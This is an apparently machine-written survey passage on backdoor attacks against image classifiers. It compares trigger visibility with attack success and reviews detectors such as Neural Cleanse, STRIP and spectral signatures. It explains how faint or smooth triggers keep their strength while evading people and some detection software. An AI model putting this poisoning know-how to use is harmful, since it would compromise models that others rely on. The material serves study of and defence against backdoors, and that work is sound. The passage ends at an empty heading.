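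Some resizing methods skip most of the pixels instead of averaging them. If the software keeps one pixel from each 7 × 7 block, a randomly placed 4 × 4 patch has about a one-in-three chance of leaving a single pixel at full contrast, and otherwise vanishes. A person who inspects the full-size image may therefore not see what the network receives. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this effect an image-scaling attack. Averaging over all the pixels largely prevents it.

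Shrinking an image also removes fine waves. A row of n pixels can hold at most n/2 cycles, so an image 224 pixels wide can contain up to 112 cycles across its width, but one 32 pixels wide can contain only 16. Good resizing software filters out anything finer, because otherwise the finer waves reappear as false, coarser ones, an effect called aliasing.

A checkerboard with one-pixel squares disappears when software halves an image's width and height by averaging 2 × 2 blocks, because every block contains two lighter and two darker pixels. *Checkerboard* (2026) similarly reports that setting the highest DCT frequencies to zero suppressed a trigger of this kind, while a coarser version was much less affected.

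FTrojan should lose about half of its pattern in the same way. Its high-frequency wave has a cycle of about 2 pixels in each direction, and its middle-frequency wave one of about 4. When software averages neighbouring pixels in pairs, a wave of frequency f (in cycles per pixel) keeps a factor of cos(πf) of its amplitude in each direction. With 15/64 cycles per pixel for the middle wave and 31/64 for the high one, this gives

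$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{15\pi}{64}\right)\approx 0.55,\qquad \cos^2\!\left(\frac{31\pi}{64}\right)\approx 0.002$$

Halving the width therefore leaves about 55% of the middle wave's amplitude and almost none of the high one's. The middle wave's cycle also shrinks from about 4 pixels to about 2, so a network trained on the original pattern may not recognise what remains.

Enlarging an image damages a patch less than shrinking it does. A 4-pixel patch on a 32-pixel image becomes a 28-pixel patch at 224 pixels. The image's PSNR hardly changes, though smooth interpolation softens the patch's edges. A patch added after enlarging keeps its sharp edges, which could make it stand out more because the enlarged image has no fine detail.

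Resizing often comes with cropping, which can move or remove a patch. Test photographs are commonly shrunk to 256 pixels on the shorter side and cropped to the central 224 × 224 pixels, which cuts at least 16 pixels from every side and can remove a small patch in the corner. Moving the patch can be enough to weaken a backdoor. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), shifting it by two or three pixels in the test images cut the ASR from 100% to below 50%. Turner and colleagues point out that random crops and flips during training, which are applied after the trigger is added, can also obscure it.

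### Why software finds patches more easily in larger images

PSNR improves as the image around a patch grows, but the trigger can also become easier to detect with software. Zeng and colleagues tested this with face photographs at ten widths from 32 to 224 pixels. Their detector was a linear model, which multiplies each DCT coefficient by a weight and adds up the results. It separated clean from triggered images better as the width increased, and Zeng and colleagues considered its performance satisfactory above about 160 pixels.

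The linear detector caught 28.4% of images with a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, where images are 32 pixels wide, and 96.9% on the face photographs, which are 224 pixels wide. The datasets also differ in content, so these two figures alone can't show that width caused the difference. The experiment with ten widths is better evidence because it used the same collection of faces throughout.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the number of coefficients. The DCT of an image has as many coefficients as the image has values, so a larger image has more of them at high frequencies, where a patch leaves its traces. The detector also has more weights for larger images, about 300,000 at 224 pixels compared with about 6,000 at 32. Extra weights alone probably don't explain the result, since a detector for CIFAR-10 with nearly 400,000 weights caught only 21.9% of the patched images.

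The smoothness of higher-resolution photographs may be another explanation. In a 224-pixel picture of a face, neighbouring pixels show points seven times closer together than in a 32-pixel picture of the same face, so their brightness usually differs less. The brightness still changes just as sharply at the edge of a patch, so the edge stands out more from its surroundings. Enlarging a small original also produces a smooth picture, because interpolation adds no real detail. If some of the faces were enlarged to reach 224 pixels, their patches may have been easier to detect than patches on photographs taken at that resolution.

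## Whether a less visible trigger is a weaker one

A patch small or faint enough to escape a person's notice may also be too small or faint for a network to learn. The usual argument is that a more intense trigger is easier both to see and to learn, so making a trigger less visible must also make it weaker.

The conclusion that a less visible trigger is weaker follows only if intensity is the only thing that varies. Triggers with different patterns can differ in visibility and in strength for reasons unrelated to how much they change the image. For example, Chen and colleagues' cartoon was much easier to see than random pixels at the same opacity. To test whether lower intensity makes a trigger harder to learn, researchers have to keep the pattern fixed and change only its intensity.

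### One patch at different opacities

For seven attacks, Lin and colleagues trained a separate network at each trigger intensity, then tested each network at every intensity. For a square patch on CIFAR-10, they varied only the opacity. They poisoned 5% of the training images and used ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. The table gives the ASR for some of the combinations.

| Opacity in training | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.3 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 0.7 | Tested at 1.0 |
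|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.3% | 16.9% | 21.6% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| 0.3 | 89.0% | 98.7% | 99.98% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 42.7% | 92.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 10.6% | 20.8% | 98.7% | 99.98% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 9.9% | 10.3% | 46.5% | 97.0% | 99.98% |

Training at opacity 0.2 left almost no backdoor, since even a fully opaque patch in the test images gave an ASR of only 26%. Training at 0.3 gave 98.7% at the same opacity. The squared change to the image grows with the square of the opacity, so the step from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the PSNR by 3.5 dB. Going from 0.3 to full opacity lowers it by another 10.5 dB but adds only 1.3 percentage points to the ASR. This patch can therefore be made much fainter with almost no loss of ASR, as long as its opacity stays above a threshold between 0.2 and 0.3.

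The threshold depends on the poisoning rate and the network as well as the patch. When Lin and colleagues doubled the poisoning rate to 10%, training at opacity 0.2 gave an ASR of 70.7% in tests at the same opacity and up to 97.6% in tests at higher ones. In a comparison of eight architectures, the ASR for training and testing at 0.2 ranged from 24.6% for VGG-16 to 99.8% for SimpleViT, a vision transformer. ResNet-18 scored 81.7% in that comparison, against 13.3% in the table above. Near the threshold, a small difference in set-up, or perhaps chance, can apparently decide whether a backdoor works.

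Some triggers gain strength more gradually. When SIG's sine wave had the same amplitude in training and testing on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 31% at an amplitude of 8 grey levels, 66% at 10, 80% at 12 and 97% at 20.

A trigger that is too faint can also harm benign accuracy, because the network has trouble separating poisoned images from clean ones. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, put a patch on handwritten digits and varied its pixel value. At a value of 3 out of 255, the ASR was 91% and benign accuracy was 89%, which is poor for such an easy dataset. At a value of 30, both were 99%. Lin and colleagues found the same tendency, but their models always lost less than two percentage points of benign accuracy.

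### Faint in training, strong in testing

In the table, a network trained with patches at opacity 0.3 responded to every fully opaque patch, while one trained with fully opaque patches hardly responded to patches at 0.3.

A simple model accounts for most of this. Suppose one internal signal grows with the patch's opacity, and training places a cut-off halfway between no patch and the patch in the training images. A network trained at full opacity should then start to respond at about 0.5, and one trained at 0.3 at about 0.15. Interpolation between the measured values puts the opacities at which the ASR passes 50% at about 0.51 and 0.14. For a network trained at 0.7, the figure is about 0.35, also half the training opacity.

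Lin and colleagues found a compatible pattern in the network units most involved in the backdoor. These units' activations for triggered and clean images moved further apart as the test opacity rose. At a given test opacity, they were closer together in a network trained on a more opaque patch.

Mixing two opacities in training removes much of the asymmetry. With a poisoning rate of 10%, no single training opacity from 0.4 to 1.0 gave an ASR above 10.6% on the faintest test patches (opacity 0.1). Using opacity 0.7 for half of the poisoned images and 0.1 for the other half raised the ASR on those patches to 92.8%. The paper's abstract gives this result for a mixture of 1.0 and 0.1, but the detailed results list 67.0% for that mixture. The results for the seven mixtures show no clear pattern, so their exact ranking may be partly due to chance.

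Training at opacity 0.1 alone failed at both poisoning rates, yet a network that has also seen stronger copies of the patch can respond reliably to one that faint. The threshold is therefore a limit on learning the pattern from faint examples alone, rather than on detecting a faint patch.

Attackers can hide the trigger only where someone might look for it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) argued that a trigger needs to be hidden in the training data, but that at test time being able to use it matters more than hiding it. Barni and colleagues had already made their trigger, a brightness ramp, more intense at test time than in training. DUBA, the attack in *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, mixes fine detail from a second picture into each image, at a lower intensity in training than in testing.

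| Setting in training | Setting in testing | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 85.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 87.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 99.98% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 99.99% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 99.2% |

Raising the test setting from 0.2 to 0.6 added only 2.3 points, while raising the training setting from 0.2 to 0.4 added 12. A stronger trigger at test time therefore helped little when the network had learned the trigger poorly. What the settings mean is not entirely clear, however. The text describes them as the intensity of the trigger, but the printed formula applies that weight to the clean image, so a higher setting would make the trigger fainter.

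Increasing a trigger's intensity at test time can even make it fail, if the increase changes the pattern. Lin and colleagues trained a network on 128-pixel photographs of faces, using a flower 8 pixels wide as the trigger. The ASR was 99.8% for the same flower, 99.5% for one 10 pixels wide and 37% for one 12 pixels wide. At 24 pixels it was 29%, about what a network without a working backdoor scores in that test. They attribute the failure to the small overlap between patches of different sizes. Enlarging the flower changes the pixels at the positions where the network learned to detect it, whereas making it more opaque strengthens the same pattern there.

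### Triggers with different patterns

In a comparison by FTrojan's designers, its faint waves had a higher ASR than a white patch, though the patch did unusually badly there. Liu, Qiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with more triggers in *LADDER* (2025). Every attack changed labels and used a 5% poisoning rate. They measured each trigger's change to the image by its L2 norm, on the 0-to-1 scale. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with the typical change per value calculated from the norm.

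| Trigger | L2 norm | Typical change (levels out of 255) | ASR | ASR after light JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 2.74 | 12.6 | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| DUBA | 1.96 | 9.0 | 99.99% | 11.2% |
| FIBA (mixes in another picture's low frequencies) | 1.84 | 8.5 | 97.6% | 82.2% |
| FTrojan | 0.49 | 2.2 | 99.8% | 9.4% |
| LADDER | 0.32 | 1.5 | 99.99% | 89.9% |

FTrojan's L2 norm is less than a fifth of the patch's, so its squared change is about 32 times smaller. LADDER's squared change is about 74 times smaller. Neither trigger is weaker than the patch. Refool's imitation of a reflection had an L2 norm of 5.92, more than twice the patch's, but the lowest ASR in the comparison, at 97.0%. All the rates are too close to 100% to show that fainter triggers are stronger, but they are good evidence that fainter triggers need not be weaker.

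The L2 norms are safer to use here than the PSNR values in the same paper. The two measures agree for FTrojan and LADDER. For the patch, the norm implies a PSNR of about 26 dB, but the paper lists 36.7 dB, which is also hard to reconcile with other measurements of similar patches.

The effect of the pattern is easier to see when both triggers are faint. A sine wave with an amplitude of 4 levels changes a typical value by 2.8 levels, slightly more than FTrojan does. Lin and colleagues trained and tested a network with that wave and got an ASR of 12%, close to chance. FTrojan's ASR was above 99% on the same dataset, at the same poisoning rate and with a similar type of network. The difference in ASR came from the patterns. The sine wave has six cycles across the picture, while FTrojan's waves are much finer and mostly in colour.

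Sometimes the more visible pattern is the stronger one. Lin and colleagues also tested blends with the Hello Kitty cartoon and with random noise. At 7% opacity, the attack success rate was 79% for the cartoon and 13% for the noise. At 10% opacity, the two were almost equal, at 90% and 88%. Visibility alone therefore does not show which of two different patterns a network will learn better.

### Why a very small change can be enough

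Intensity measures how much a triggered image differs from its original, but the network never compares the two. It has to separate triggered images from clean ones in general, so a trigger's strength depends on how unusual its change is among clean images.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues made this precise for a classifier with two classes and a trigger that adds the same change to every image. They bound the error on triggered images, meaning how far the network's output is from the label the attacker wants. If we measure error as the absolute difference between two probabilities, their bound becomes

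$$R_{\text{triggered}}\le\frac{R_{\text{poisoned}}+h}{\rho}$$

Here ρ is the poisoning rate and R_poisoned is the ordinary error of a model trained on the poisoned dataset, which usually shrinks as the dataset grows. The remaining term, h, measures overlap. For each class, we measure the positions of clean images along the trigger's direction and find the share that lie further from the class average than a quarter of the trigger's length. The larger of the two shares is h. The bound holds for any trigger at right angles to the difference between the two class averages. A trigger that points partly along that difference must also be long enough for the bound to hold.

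Suppose the values along the trigger's direction follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a trigger of length s,

$$h=2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{s}{4\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The overlap depends only on the ratio s/σ. Imagine one DCT coefficient that varies by 60 from picture to picture and another that varies by 3. A change of 480 to the first gives an overlap of 4.6%, and so does a change of 24 to the second. The smaller change has one four-hundredth of the squared error, which is a gain of 26 dB in PSNR at no cost in this measure of strength.

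For a trigger of fixed length, the best direction is therefore the one in which clean images vary least. If they do not vary at all in some direction, then in theory a trigger of any size along it will succeed, because clean and triggered images do not overlap. Wang, Kundu and colleagues tested the effect of direction on two artificial clouds of points that were more spread out horizontally than vertically. Vertical triggers gave the lowest error on triggered points. On CIFAR-10, they found that WaNet's warp and two other subtle triggers made relatively larger changes than a BadNets patch in the directions where images vary little.

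The theory leaves out some limits that apply to real images. Rounding pixel values to whole levels removes changes that are too small. A network also has to find the right direction during training, and whether it does depends on more than how much clean images vary. In FTrojan, a single-wave trigger worked at a low frequency but failed at a somewhat higher one, although photographs usually vary less there. The theory explains why faint triggers can work, but it can't predict the ASR of a particular one.

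Making a given pattern fainter changes only s, not the direction, so the trigger overlaps more with clean images. The usual argument therefore applies to fading a patch but not to comparing a patch with a wave.

### Where the cost of stealth goes

A faint trigger can keep its strength, but its designer often has to give up something else.

Lin and colleagues got their patch to work at opacity 0.2 by doubling the poisoning rate, which meant altering 5,000 images instead of 2,500. The extra poisoned images can cancel the stealth gained from a fainter patch. Suppose an inspector looks at 500 randomly chosen images and has a 4% chance of noticing the patch in each poisoned one. At a poisoning rate of 5%, about 25 of the 500 images carry the patch, and the chance of noticing at least one is 64%. If a fainter patch halves the chance per image but needs twice the poisoning rate, the inspector still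 has a 64% chance of noticing it.

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) describe a related trade-off for detection by software in *Pick your Poison*. Poisoning more images makes a backdoor more robust, meaning more likely to survive attempts to repair the model, but also easier to detect. With trusted images equal to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, their repair method removed every backdoor they tested and reduced accuracy by at most 2%. They conclude that studies which measure only robustness or only detectability overestimate the threat, because a real attacker needs a backdoor that is both robust and hard to detect. Their trade-off concerns the number of poisoned images and does not directly address how visible the poisoning is in each one.

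**Changed labels.** Most of the nearly invisible triggers with an ASR close to 100% rely on wrong labels, which can give the attack away. With true labels, FTrojan needed a larger change to the image and still had a slightly lower ASR. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a trigger that keeps the true labels and also seems hard to see. Twenty people who had heard what such triggers typically look like tried to pick the one poisoned image out of five. They were wrong 80.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 images, 80.4% on ImageNet images and 79.5% on photographs of cars, compared with 80% for guessing. This is much stronger evidence than Gao and colleagues' 100 answers because the test used 200 sets of images per dataset. However, the poisoning rate was 20%, compared with 0.3% for the visible patch that Tajalli and colleagues tested. The researchers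 chose this rate, and the trigger may work at a lower one, but it fits the general finding that clean-label attacks need more poisoned images.

BppAttack, which reduces each colour from 256 shades to 32, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.9% with its own training method. When Lin and colleagues trained on the poisoned data in the ordinary way, with what appears to be the same number of shades, the ASR was 10.8%, no better than chance. They had to reduce the colours to about 8 shades to reach 86%. The trigger was practically the same in the 99.9% and 10.8% results, so almost all of its strength in the first came from the training method.

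*BackWeak* studies backdoors in distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The paper calls a trigger weak if adding it to an image raises a clean model's probability of predicting the target class by no more than a small margin, such as 0.1. A trigger that is weak in this sense can still have a high ASR after poisoning. On CIFAR-10, a clean teacher assigned 4.9% of images with a faint trigger to the target class. After gentle retraining with the trigger, the teacher assigned 99.97% to that class, while its benign accuracy fell from 90.6% to 88.0%.

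Students distilled from this teacher on clean images inherited the backdoor. With standard distillation, their ASR was 93% to 99% on CIFAR-10, but only 70% to 81% on 50 ImageNet classes. The teacher's ASR was almost 100% in both cases, so the weak trigger lowered ASR only when the backdoor had to pass to another network. The attacker must also control the teacher's training.

*BackWeak* also shows that ASR alone can be a misleading measure of a backdoor's strength. The trigger from ADBA, an earlier attack on distillation, sent 94.4% of CIFAR-10 images to the target class in a clean model, so its high ASR is little evidence of a strong backdoor. Testing each optimised trigger on a clean model would show how much of its strength comes from poisoning.

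How well a trigger survives image processing depends on which frequencies carry it and what the processing removes. Light JPEG compression cut FTrojan's ASR from 99.8% to 9.4%, while the patch kept 97.9%. FTrojan's high frequencies explain this drop more than its faintness does, since LADDER's trigger is even fainter but uses low frequencies, and it kept 89.9%. But a slight blur, averaging over 3 × 3 pixels, cut the patch's ASR to 15.1%.

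A physical trigger also needs to be stronger than the digital one used in training. Lin and colleagues photographed scenes with stickers and with sheets of translucent plastic. The attacks worked when the object was larger or more opaque than the digital trigger, and failed when it was smaller or fainter.

### The trade-off that remains

For a given pattern, network, poisoning rate, choice of labels and training method, there is a minimum trigger intensity below which the backdoor fails. Near that minimum, making the trigger less visible weakens it. Well above the minimum, making it fainter barely weakens it, at least until someone compresses or resizes the images. A different pattern can have a much lower minimum, so comparing two patterns tests the trade-off between visibility and strength only if everything else is the same.

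Experiments that search for a trigger can make this look like a more general conflict. Liu and colleagues trained a trigger and a network together on CIFAR-10 to minimise

$$\alpha\cdot\text{loss}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\|t\|_2$$

where the loss is the network's total penalty on clean and poisoned images and t is the trigger. A high α favours strength, and a low α favours a small change. They tried values of α from 0 to 1, ten times each. As α rose, the attack failed less often and the trigger grew. They take this as evidence that strength and stealth are in conflict. Nearly all of the change, however, happened between α = 0.4 and α = 0.5, and at 0.45 the results varied widely from run to run. This is also what a threshold would produce. Below it, the trigger does not work, so the search can shrink it without making the attack any worse. Above it, the attack works, and the runs near the boundary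 can go either way.

LADDER avoids choosing a single α by scoring each trigger in a collection of candidates separately on three goals: strength, a small L2 norm, and low frequencies that should survive image processing. It discards a candidate if another is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form a Pareto front, where, by definition, improving one goal means giving up some of another. Most triggers are not on this front, and a designer can make those fainter without making them weaker.

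The search found a trigger with a smaller L2 norm and a higher ASR than all the earlier triggers, including the patch, FTrojan and FIBA, except DUBA and one other, which matched its ASR with much larger changes. Liu and colleagues judged visibility by scores and example images and did not test viewers, so the evidence that the trigger is less visible is weaker than the evidence that it changes the image less. They also ran the search in the low, middle and high frequency bands. Before any processing, the ASR was above 99% in all three. After light JPEG compression, it was 89.9% for the low band, 9.7% for the middle and 9.2% for the high.

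## What software detects that people miss

A trigger's frequencies affect whether software can detect it and whether it survives compression. People look at what a picture shows, so they notice an odd square and overlook faint noise. Software can measure how much fine detail a picture contains, or how a network responds to it, and by those measures the noise may be easier to find than the square.

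### The average spectrum of a triggered image

Zeng and colleagues computed the discrete cosine transform of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and averaged the size of each coefficient, then did the same for images with triggers. They repeated this with 1,000 larger photographs of faces. Across the two sets they tested eight triggers, including a white square, a blended cartoon, a watermark made of text and a symbol, noise with a limited L0 or L2 norm, and facial features drawn by a generative network. In clean images, the coefficients shrink steadily as the frequency rises. Every trigger made the high-frequency coefficients clearly larger, and two collections of traffic signs gave the same result.

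The DCT of a sum is the sum of the DCTs, so adding a trigger to a picture adds the trigger's spectrum to the picture's. A patch adds high frequencies because it is small and has sharp edges. In norm-limited noise, neighbouring values differ almost at random, so its power is spread fairly evenly over all frequencies. Under the 1/f² rule, the power of a natural image drops 256-fold between one cycle and 16 cycles across a 32-pixel image, so the ratio of evenly spread noise power to image power is 256 times as high at 16 cycles as at one. Generative networks build a picture by enlarging smaller internal ones, which leaves regular traces in the fine detail.

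For blends, Zeng and colleagues blame the mixing of two unrelated pictures, but that explanation is doubtful. Suppose both pictures are photographs with the same average power P(f) at frequency f. A blend with opacity α then has the average power

$$\big[(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2\big]\,P(f)$$

With α = 0.2, this is 0.68 P(f) at every frequency, so mixing weakens fine and coarse detail by the same proportion. The excess more likely comes from the cartoon's hard outlines.

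### A detector trained on artificial disturbances

Zeng and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network to tell clean images from disturbed ones by their DCTs. They made the disturbed images by adding random white or coloured rectangles, noise, shadows or a faint copy of another picture. None of the triggers in the test appeared in training. For comparison, they trained the same kind of detector on raw pixels. The table shows the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that each version found.

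| Trigger | Found from the DCT | Found from pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 90.5% | 1.4% |
| Blended cartoon | 96.3% | 30.9% |
| Watermark | 99.99% | 72.2% |
| Noise with a limited L2 norm | 99.99% | 56.5% |
| Noise with a limited L0 norm | 100% | 0% |

Over all triggers on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and faces, the DCT detector found 98.5% on average.

The white square, the trigger here that people spot most easily, was the hardest for the detector to find. The difference was larger with the linear detector, which missed most of the images with the square but found every image with L2-limited noise. A plain square changes an image mostly at low and middle frequencies, where photographs already have plenty of power, while much more of the noise is at high frequencies.

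The DCT is reversible, so it only rearranges the information in the pixels into a form that a small network can use more easily. A convolutional network can learn to recognise a white square in pixels, so the 1.4% probably reflects how the pixel detector learned from its artificial examples. That detector flagged patched images slightly less often than clean ones.

Because half of the test images were clean, the published accuracies imply that the DCT detector wrongly flagged about 2.3% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 1.4% on faces and 12% on traffic signs. Even at 2.3%, most flagged images are false alarms when poisoned images are rare. If 150 of 50,000 training images carry the patch, the detector should find about 136 of them and also flag some 1,150 clean ones, so only about one flagged image in nine has the trigger. The owner could discard all the flagged images, which make up less than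 3% of the training set, or check them by eye, though people would be able to spot only a visible trigger such as a white square, not invisible noise.

Zeng and colleagues trained the detector on disturbances they chose to imitate the usual ways of inserting a trigger, either pasting something into the picture or changing all of it. The detection rates therefore apply to triggers of roughly those kinds, although the paper describes the detector as needing no prior knowledge of the attack and its training did not include the particular triggers.

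The detector's accuracy also depends on what ordinary images look like. When applied to traffic signs, the CIFAR-10 version found 99.6% of patched images but also flagged 63% of clean ones. The researchers then retrained it briefly with 100 clean traffic signs and 100 disturbed copies. In the patch test, false alarms fell to about 17% and the detector still found 96% of the patches, but its detection of blends fell from 96% to 46%. On a second collection of traffic signs, the same kind of retraining raised detection of blends from 86% to 92%. The researchers attribute this better result to a closer match between the sets of images.

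### A trigger without the high frequencies

Having found this weakness, Zeng and colleagues designed a trigger that lacks it. Their smooth trigger is an optimised one, and in outline the search minimises

$$\sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(\delta)$$

where f is the network trained on the poisoned data, Ω measures how rough the change δ is, and λ sets how much roughness counts. The first part favours a strong trigger and the other part favours one that varies gradually across the picture.

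With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the smooth trigger had an ASR of 97.25%. Benign accuracy was 84.54%, compared with 85.50% without a backdoor. Triggers made by blurring ordinary patches and pictures worked much less well. Five of them had an average ASR of 75.54%, and benign accuracy fell to 76.29%. A trigger designed without fine detail can therefore be strong, even though removing the fine detail from an existing trigger weakens it considerably.

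After one pass through the training data, the smooth trigger's ASR was already around 95%, although the network still classified fewer than 30% of its training images correctly. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the trigger contains features that are easy to learn. Another explanation is that the search used a clean network and favoured patterns that already changed its predictions. If so, some of the 97.25% might have occurred without poisoning, as with the distillation trigger that sent most images to the target class in a clean model.

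They also used the smooth trigger to improve the detector. Retraining it on a single blurred pattern let it recognise that pattern (95.67% accuracy) but not other blurred ones. After retraining on 20,000 images, half of them with the smooth trigger, it detected 89.37% of images with blurred triggers that were not in its training data. When the detector screened images before classification, the smooth trigger's ASR fell to 19.72%, or 18.03% if the detector had also removed poisoned images from the classifier's training set.

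Zeng and colleagues attribute the wider success to how hard the smooth trigger is to detect. Inside the detector, images with this trigger lay closer to clean images than images with any of the blurred patterns did. A boundary that separates these hard cases from clean images will usually separate the easier ones too. On traffic signs, the original detector found 55% of the images with a smooth trigger and left an ASR of 41%, while the retrained one found 86% and left an ASR of 13%. In both experiments, though, the detector was trained on the same smooth trigger it was tested on, so the results don't show how well it would handle one from a separate search.

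### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A detector can also examine the network instead of the images, which suits a customer who receives a finished model and never sees the training data. *Neural Cleanse* starts from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Getting a clean network to label every image "bird" takes a large change to the images, whereas in a network with a backdoor for that label, adding the trigger is enough.

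Neural Cleanse tests each label in turn. For a label t, it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that send clean images to t while covering as little as possible:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|m_{ij}|$$

This is the formula for a patch, except that the mask can also take values between 0 and 1, which makes it partly transparent. The search gives one mask size s for every label. The method then looks for a label whose mask is unusually small, using the index

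$$\frac{|s_t-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. An index above 2, on the small side, marks the label as suspicious.

All six backdoored networks in the tests had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. Four of the backdoors used a white square. On traffic signs, the search recovered a patch of nearly the right size (14.7 pixels, compared with 16) in the right place. Two of the networks also produced false alarms for individual labels, including 23 in a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels.

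This method assumes that the trigger is small, so it is least suited to the triggers that people notice most easily. When the researchers enlarged the square on traffic signs, detection failed beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. By then the backdoor's mask was no longer unusually small, because changing the images' label without the backdoor took a mask of similar size. The limit depends on the dataset, and was 18% of the image for handwritten digits with ten labels and 39% for faces with 1,283.

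The same arithmetic suggests that perturbation triggers are a problem for Neural Cleanse. A blend at 20% opacity needs a mask of 0.2 at each of 1,024 pixels, for a total of 205, compared with 16 for a 4 × 4 patch and 196 for the 14 × 14 patch at the limit. Neural Cleanse might still find a smaller pattern that activates the same backdoor. For a large watermark on face photographs, it recovered a mask about a sixth the size of the original. A warp fits the assumption even less well, because no single mask and pattern can describe it.

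### Predictions that survive mixing

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses a different property of a trigger, which is that it overrides everything else in the picture. As each image arrives at a working model, the method lays other pictures over it, one at a time, and records the prediction for each mixture. The predictions vary when a clean "8" is mixed with other digits, but an "8" with the trigger gets the target label nearly every time.

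The entropy of the predictions measures this variety. For N mixtures and M classes,

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

where y is the probability of class i for mixture n. Confident predictions give an entropy close to zero, so STRIP flags images whose entropy falls below a threshold. The user sets this threshold from clean images alone, by choosing how many false alarms to accept. With 100 mixtures per image and false alarms set at 0.5%, the method missed none of 2,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images for either a small or a large trigger. On handwritten digits, with false alarms at 1%, it missed 1.85% of images with a white square.

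STRIP doesn't depend on the trigger being easy to see. It missed 0.10% of triggered images when the trigger was almost imperceptible, at 10% opacity. It also separated every clean image from every image with a cartoon blended over the whole picture at 30% opacity, but the margin was narrow. The lowest entropy for a clean image was 0.0035, and the highest for a blended one was 0.0024. With the small patch, the lowest entropy for a clean image was 0.029, and the highest for a triggered one was less than 0.00000001.

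The assumption therefore fits any trigger, local or spread out, that still dominates the model's prediction when another picture partly covers it. Opaque patches fit it best. Warps probably fit it less well, because the overlaid picture adds undistorted edges.

### Separate groups inside the network

Training can make a tiny trigger prominent inside the network. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) used triggers as small as one pixel. A grey pixel in the sky beside an aeroplane could be mistaken for cloud, and a brown pixel on a car for dirt. With 250 poisoned images, the attack success rate was about 90%.

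The poisoned images were too faint a signal to detect in the raw pixels, but they could be distinguished from clean ones in the later layers of the trained network. Training amplifies the network's response to the trigger because the trigger is strong evidence for the target label.

The method takes all images with one label and finds the direction along which their internal representations vary most. Each image's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. The method removes the images with the highest scores, and the owner then retrains the network. Adding mislabelled aeroplanes to the birds raised the largest singular value, which measures variation along the main direction, from 1,194 to 1,613. The next largest value rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. After removal and retraining, the share of triggered images that received the target label was within one percentage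 point of the share for a network trained on clean data.

Tran and colleagues also proved when this method must work. Let μ be the average representation of each group, σ² a limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and ε the share of poisoned images under the label. The groups are separable if

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

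With ε = 5%, a gap of about 11σ between the averages is sufficient for the method to work, though it can also succeed with a smaller one. In raw pixels, a one-pixel trigger falls far short of that gap. It moves an image by at most 255 × √3 ≈ 442, while differences in average brightness of 30 levels between pictures spread the images by 30 × √3,072 ≈ 1,660.

A simpler approach divides the images of each class into two clusters. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) groups them by the responses of the network's last hidden layer. A clean class usually splits into two groups of about equal size, while in a poisoned class the size of one group matches the share of poisoned images. In tests with marked digits and Post-it notes on stop signs, over 99% of the poisoned images were clustered separately from the genuine ones.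 A person can then check the suspicious group and would see the wrong labels even if the trigger were invisible.

Clustering has more trouble with very small triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering cannot separate the two groups well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues succeeded with such triggers, perhaps because their method needs only one direction with unusual variation rather than two compact groups.

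Tajalli and colleagues recently found that this separation has little to do with visibility. They measured it with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups lie far apart and near 0 when they overlap. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. Narcissus is a clean-label attack that changes nearly every pixel value by about 16 levels in the training images.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | PSNR in training (dB) | Silhouette score | ASR |
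|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 5% | 25.8 | 0.507 | 100% |
| BppAttack | 5% | 40.5 | 0.500 | 99.8% |
| WaNet | 5% | 31.5 | 0.382 | 98.5% |
| Narcissus | 5% | 24.2 | 0.491 | 100% |
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.3% | 25.8 | 0.355 | 100% |
| Narcissus | 0.3% | 24.2 | −0.007 | 98.9% |

Measured by squared error, BppAttack changes an image about 30 times less than the patch does, yet its poisoned images are just as far from the clean ones in the network's internal representations. Narcissus, at a 0.3% poisoning rate, changes images more than the patch does, but its poisoned images are mixed in with the clean ones in those representations, and the backdoor still works.

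The labels probably explain much of this. Narcissus poisons images that already belong to the target class, so the network would tend to group them with the clean images of that class. At a 5% poisoning rate, they make up half of the class and form a separate group. Cluster methods therefore work best against attacks that change labels, whether the trigger is a patch or a perturbation, and should be less reliable against a small number of correctly labelled poisoned images.

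### Detection results from 2025 and 2026

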